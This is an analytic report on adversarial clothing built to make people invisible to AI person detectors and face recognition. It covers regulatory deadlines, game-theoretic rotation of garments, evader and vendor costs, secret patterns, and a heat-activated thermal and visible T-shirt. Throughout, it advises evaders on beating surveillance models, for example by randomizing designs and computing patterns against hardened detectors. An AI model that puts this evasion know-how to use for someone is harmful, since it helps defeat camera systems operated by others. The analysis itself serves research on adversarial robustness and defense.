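These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the uses in Annex III, including biometrics. AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The amending law was published on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later. The delay was partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements weren't ready.

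A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, such as police face recognition, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private stadium operator could run a face recognition system from 2026 indefinitely without any duty under Article 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

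This gives vendors a reason not to harden older products thoroughly. Fine-tuning a detector on one published shirt changes its weights but may not be a significant design change. Replacing the backbone with an adversarially trained one, or adding a wavelet filter, is more likely to count as significant, and the whole system would then have to meet every high-risk requirement and go through a conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council don't say when retraining becomes a significant design change. Until somebody does, a cautious vendor may prefer small updates against known shirts to training methods that also help against unknown ones.

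## How evaders adapt: rotation, secrecy and switchable fabric

Small updates against known shirts work because the wearer keeps wearing the same garment, the vendor can get a picture of its pattern, and the pattern is visible all day. Evaders have tried to change all three conditions. They can switch between several designs, keep them secret from the vendor, or wear fabric that shows its pattern only when they want it to.

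### Choosing a garment at random

If somebody always wears the same shirt, the vendor can install the model that detects it best. If they pick a shirt at random each morning, the vendor has to choose a model without knowing which one they will wear. Game theorists call one fixed choice a *pure strategy* and a probability distribution over such choices a *mixed strategy*.

In the earlier example of the game, shirt A evades model 1 90% of the time and model 2 20% of the time, while shirt B evades them 30% and 80% of the time. An evader who commits to one shirt can be sure of only 30%. If they wear A with probability q and B otherwise, their success rates are

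against model 1: 90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q
against model 2: 20q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 60q

The vendor will install whichever model gives the lower evasion rate, so the evader does best by making the two rates equal. Wearing A on five days out of twelve (q = 5/12) does this, giving 55% against either model. The vendor can also randomize. By tossing a coin between its models, it holds the evader to 55%, where a single fixed model would have allowed 80%. Meunier and colleagues note that earlier work usually let only one side randomize, and argue that both have to.

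Rotation helps here because shirt A fails on model 2 and shirt B fails on model 1. If B instead evaded model 1 85% of the time and model 2 15% of the time, no mixture would do better than wearing A every day, because both shirts would fail on model 2.

The same calculation works for the ten models and four sets of clothes that Zhang and colleagues filmed. The table shows how often the wearer stays undetected when the vendor picks the best of the ten models in reply:

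| Clothes the evader owns | Best single set every day | Best random mix |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes for the undefended detector and for FNC | 7.81% | 7.81% |
| Those and the clothes for AdvOD | 46.88% | 52.68% |
| Those and the ensemble clothes | 64.84% | 66.64% |

Rotating only the first two sets gains nothing, because AdvOD (the detector trained on faint noise) detects both. With the clothes for AdvOD added, the evader should wear those about two days in three and the clothes for FNC on the other days. These two sets do badly against different models, so mixing them gains almost six points. With the ensemble clothes, which already target three models at once, rotation adds less than two points, or about two frames out of 128. An evader with money for one more design should probably spend it on a pattern that works better across several models, rather than on another set to rotate.

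All this assumes the vendor runs one model at a time. If it runs both models from the two-shirt example on every frame, shirt A evades detection at most 20% of the time and shirt B at most 30%, so no mixture of the two can exceed 30%.

People may also be bad at choosing randomly. Somebody who keeps one shirt for protests and another for shopping isn't randomizing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) questions whether real players follow mixed strategies, but gives the defender a good reason to use one anyway, since the defender's best mixture limits the largest loss the attacker can cause, however the attacker behaves. The evader's mixture gives a similar guarantee, but only against the models the evader knew about when working it out.

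The *double oracle* method is a standard way to build a good wardrobe when nobody can list every possible garment. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) uses it for a similar contest over fake data in traffic routing. The method starts with a few options on each side and finds the best mixture for both. Each side then adds the option that does best against the other's current mixture, and the calculation repeats until new options stop helping. For clothing, the evader would compute a pattern against a weighted group of models, and the vendor would train a model on a weighted collection of garments. The tests by Zhang and colleagues cover roughly the evader's half of one round.

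A commenter under Schneier's post describes a form of rotation that needs no computing, in which young people move in tight groups, swap loose clothing, or all wear nearly identical puffer jackets. This is an anecdote, and the commenter thinks that for now the young people have to confuse juries, not the AI. Still, these habits break the link between a person and a garment, and plain jackets have no adversarial pattern for a vendor to train on.

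### The price of a shirt and of a training round

Rotating among a fixed set of shirts works only until the vendor has trained on all of them, after which the evader needs new ones. Weckert's shirt costs $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. The average pledge for noRecognition clothes was about $171, based on the totals rawveg reports, though some backers may have ordered more than one item.

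The vendor's cost is harder to estimate. A full PBCAT training run took 352 card-hours, or about $700 at a guessed $2 per card-hour. Checking the new model for a small loss of accuracy would take roughly 40,000 labeled pedestrians, or $4,000 at a guessed ten cents each. The total of $4,700 is about the price of 61 of Weckert's shirts. Fine-tuning on one shirt would use much less computing, but the checking would cost about the same.

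So if a design has more than about 60 owners, replacing all their shirts costs more than one round of training. At $77 a shirt, the 1,138 people who backed noRecognition would pay about $88,000 in total, enough for nearly 19 rounds. One round also covers every camera that receives the update and every other design in the training set.

When a design has a single owner, the evader pays $77, while the vendor would have to spend thousands to detect one person. The vendor would probably not bother unless it could add the pattern to an update it was already planning.

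An individual's cost also depends on how long shirts last. If a camera has a 10% chance each month of receiving a model that defeats the shirt, a shirt lasts ten months on average, so replacing each one as it fails costs about $92 a year. But the wearer can't tell when a shirt has stopped working. Someone who replaces it every three months pays $308 a year, and each time has a 27% chance of discarding a shirt that has already failed on that camera.

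### Patterns the vendor hasn't seen

The noRecognition project keeps its strongest patterns off the internet, which leaves vendors fewer pictures to train on. According to Fast Company, the project planned 50 each of a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt, every one with a pattern generated for a single person. Those 150 garments are far fewer than the number of backers three weeks later, so either the project enlarged the runs or many backers will get something else, perhaps the stickers and patches that are also in the line.

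Giving each buyer a different pattern limits the damage when one becomes known. Suppose every owner has a 1% chance each month of appearing in a picture that reaches the vendor. A pattern with 50 owners then has about a 60% chance of staying unknown for a month and almost no chance of lasting a year. A pattern with 1,138 owners would almost certainly become known within a month. A pattern with one owner has an 89% chance of lasting the year, but a unique print also makes its owner easy to recognize.

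Wearing the garment gives away part of the secret at once because, as TechSpot notes, the wearer still appears in the footage. The operator has a picture of the design from the first day, perhaps a very good one, without knowing it. On live video, the secret can last until somebody notices that the detector has drawn no box around the wearer. Secrecy protects the wearer much less in recordings, because a later model can search them without anyone knowing what to look for.

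Secrecy also covers only the finished pattern, so the vendor can still learn a lot from the method. hamradio.my describes the project as open source. One group of the project's computers improves patterns by following the detector's gradients, and another evolves them and tests them on other detectors. The gradient search balances the same three terms as the 2019 cardboard patch. rawveg, citing the security publication *Dark Reading*, reports that Swearingen tried shirts covered in text and in dozens of human faces before settling on dense geometric noise.

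A vendor could use all of this to make its own noRecognition-style patterns to train on. In the photo experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the face recognition company only had to run the users' tools. It is unclear whether the project has also released the trained software that now produces its best patterns. If it hasn't, the vendor's imitations may be weaker than the project's own patterns.

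Secrecy hinders outside testers more than vendors. Testers can measure the examples on the website, but the project chose those because it was willing to give them away, so testers would learn little about the clothes it sells. Swearingen's own results cover the whole search, so buyers cannot tell from them how well a particular hoodie works.

If each buyer gets a different pattern, a tester could publish results for some garments while the other patterns stay secret, though no one seems to have tried this. The tester could buy ten garments, film people wearing them, and publish the pictures with the results. If the garments' success rates typically differed from one another by about 15 points, testing ten would estimate the average for the whole line to within about ten points. The seller's software could replace the ten exposed patterns in minutes, and the seller would have an answer to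 Schneier's complaint that nobody has seriously tested such clothes.

### Weckert's public shirt

Simon Weckert has made his adversarial shirt public. It has been shown at Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival for art and technology, where his text calls it a textile "that makes you invisible to AI". He photographed and filmed it at Kottbusser Tor, and anybody can buy one. His page names the academic code he used to train the pattern, and anyone can use that code for free. A vendor therefore has the pattern, film of people wearing it and the means to produce as many similar patterns as it likes.

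The same openness lets other people check the shirt. Anybody who owns one can run YOLO on a laptop and see whether the bounding box disappears, as Koebler did with Weckert's own setup. The page is also more careful than most sellers about what such a test means, noting that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting.

The page lists the study by Zhang and colleagues among the research behind the shirt, which could mislead buyers. He used the code for AdvTexture, from 2022, so the ensemble clothes' results against defended detectors don't apply to the shirt.

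Weckert loses little by publishing everything, because he calls the shirt a visible signal that not everyone consents to "being read by machines" and says it is not a tool for evading the police. But for a buyer who wants to avoid detection, the shirt will probably stop working sooner because he published everything.

### A T-shirt that changes when heated

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until built-in heating pads reveal its adversarial pattern. The outermost layer is a black dye that turns transparent when warm. Beneath it are the printed pattern, the thin heating pads, and a fabric layer that insulates the wearer from the heat.

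The wearer switches on the heating pads, which run from a portable power bank through a small temperature controller. The dye sits in microscopic capsules with a solvent and is black while the solvent is solid. As the cloth warms from 28 to 32 °C, the solvent melts, the dye loses its color, and the printed pattern shows through. The pattern begins to appear after 30 seconds and is complete within 50.

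The pads also appear to a thermal camera as warm polygons on the wearer's chest. Long and colleagues first varied the polygons' corners and proportions and kept the shapes that hid the most people from a thermal detector. They then fixed the shape and optimized the colors inside it against an ordinary detector, using random distortions like those in the 2019 loop. Heating the pads therefore changes what both thermal and ordinary cameras record.

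In the digital tests, the team pasted the patterns onto people in standard photo collections, covering at most 30% of the body. They had first fine-tuned every detector on pedestrian images, but none had any defense. The table gives the attack success rate at a threshold of 0.5. The thermal rival is an earlier attack that uses blocks which change how warm parts of the body look:

| Detector | Heated shirt's pattern, ordinary photos | 2019 cardboard patch, ordinary photos | Heated shirt's pattern, thermal images | Earlier thermal attack |
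|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 34.6% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 31.4% | 88.6% | 75.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 29.7% | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 25.2% | 80.2% | 65.8% |

The pattern works much better on thermal images than on ordinary photos, where it fails about half the time. It does worst against DETR, a transformer detector, in both columns.

For the physical tests, the team made T-shirts from the ten patterns that had performed best in digital tests. Each pattern measured at most 50 by 50 centimeters and sat in the middle of the shirt. A drone camera filmed people wearing the shirts in a room, an elevator, a shopping mall and a street. Long and colleagues' summary gives a success rate above 80%, but the results are only pictures and videos, with no count of frames or people. In one example, the detectors' confidence in the person fell after heating from 0.84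 on thermal video and 0.85 on ordinary video to below 0.4 on both.

The shirt did better on film than in pasted photographs, which is odd. Choosing the ten best patterns would explain some of the difference, and filming mostly from the front would explain more. The shirt worked at up to 30 meters, much farther than most printed clothes, perhaps because the drone's camera can zoom. Beyond 30 meters, only the thermal effect remained. The shirt also worked only at viewing angles within 35 degrees, so someone walking across a camera's view would probably be detected.

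The pads can give off up to 0.4 watts per square centimeter, so covering 500 square centimeters of the chest would draw up to 200 watts, more than many power banks can supply. By a rough estimate that ignores wind, keeping that area 12 degrees warmer than the air should take only about 6 watts, so a 74-watt-hour power bank might last half a day. The team doesn't report the shirt's actual power consumption or battery life.

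Weather is a bigger problem. A black shirt in direct summer sun can easily get warmer than 32 °C, which would make the pattern appear whether or not the wearer wanted it. Switching it off may also take a while, because the dye turns black again only about three degrees below the temperature at which it became transparent, and the cloth has to cool by itself. On a warm evening it might not cool enough. The team notes that a different solvent would change the switching temperature, but raising it would take more power and put hotter pads close to the skin.

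Heating the shirt only when needed gives the vendor fewer chances to see the pattern. On the way to the square and back, the wearer is one of thousands of people in black T-shirts, and neither a patch alarm nor a clothing search can pick them out. But the pattern is fully visible to the camera the wearer wants to evade, and the vendor would want exactly that footage for training. The print under the dye never changes, so one update that handles it defeats the shirt for good.

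Always-on clothing currently performs better than switchable clothing that does the same job. The always-on outfit in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* also targets ordinary and thermal cameras together. Five volunteers wore it in groups of two to four, at 2 to 15 meters and from every direction. The researchers compared it with ordinary clothes, a random pattern and a hand-held patch. Long and two of his co-authors also worked on AdvTiles, the camouflage by Wang and colleagues, which covers the whole outfit. A single chest patch gives up that coverage so that the shirt can look plain when the patch is off.

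### Screens, infrared light and projected faces

A screen can change its pattern completely. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) put screens on a car. The method groups the training pictures by the angle from which the camera sees the car, computes a patch for each group, and divides the pictures further if the patches don't work well enough. As the car moves, the screens switch to the patch for the camera's current angle. When the car had screens on its side and rear, YOLOv2 missed it in 90% of video frames, according to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022).

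Evaders switch patterns because a fixed patch loses strength when the camera's position changes. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) explains this problem and mentions that patches on a portable screen performed well, but gives no figure. A car is rigid and has room for flat screens, but a pedestrian would need a bright, bendable display across the chest and would have to know where the camera is. On a street with several cameras, a patch chosen for one angle may be wrong for another.

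If someone built a working wearable screen, it would weaken the vendor's advantage more than any fabric could, because the wearer could download a new pattern for free after each detector update. The wearer would still have to find out that an update had happened and would need a model to compute the new pattern on.

Other devices change how the face looks rather than the outline of the body. Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement* describes a ball cap from researchers at Alibaba and several universities that shines a pattern of infrared light, invisible to people, at systems that use infrared to recognize faces. Freethink says it "completely crashes the algorithm" but gives no success rate. Biometric Update's *Hiding from AI might not work* mentions a Dutch plan for a headdress that shows a still image of another person's face over the wearer's. A person detector would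 still find both wearers, since their bodies look the same.

### Against a detector trained on generated attacks

All of these tactics target vendors that respond to particular designs. A vendor that generates attacks during training, with a method like PBCAT, doesn't need to see any garment. The PBCAT-trained detector found most people wearing clothes designed to fool other detection models.

Rotation then loses most of its value. If no garment in the wardrobe was designed to beat a hardened detector, the evader goes undetected in at most 7.81% of frames, however they rotate their clothes (first row of the wardrobe table). Adding more such garments doesn't help, because one training run can harden the detector against all of them. Rotation helps only when some of the garments beat a hardened model. If an evader owns several that do, the gain depends on whether they fail against different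 hardened models, and Zhang and colleagues tested only one such model.

Secrecy helps only if the pattern can evade the hardened detector. The ensemble clothes evaded AdvOD in most frames, and the vendor's obvious next step would be to train on pictures of them. If the pattern is unpublished and has only one owner, the vendor can't do that until somebody notices it in the footage. The vendor could still run another round of general training against stronger generated attacks, but Bayer and colleagues found that repeated rounds recover only part of the lost accuracy. So secrecy is probably the most useful of the three adaptations against a well-prepared vendor, provided that the evader first computes the pattern on a hardened detector.

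The heated shirt is likely to do worse than full clothing here. Its visible pattern is a chest patch, which most published defenses were designed to stop, and PBCAT did better against an adaptive patch than against adaptive clothing. The shirt's thermal attack may work for longer, because PBCAT's tests used ordinary photographs and the defenses tried against *Infrared Invisible Clothing* recovered less than half of the detection quality on thermal images. A system that combines visible-light and thermal cameras would still detect the wearer if either detector were robust enough and the software accepted a detection from one sensor alone.

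A heat-activated pattern has one benefit that no amount of detector training can remove. The cameras on the way home record a black T-shirt, whether or not the camera in the square detects the wearer.
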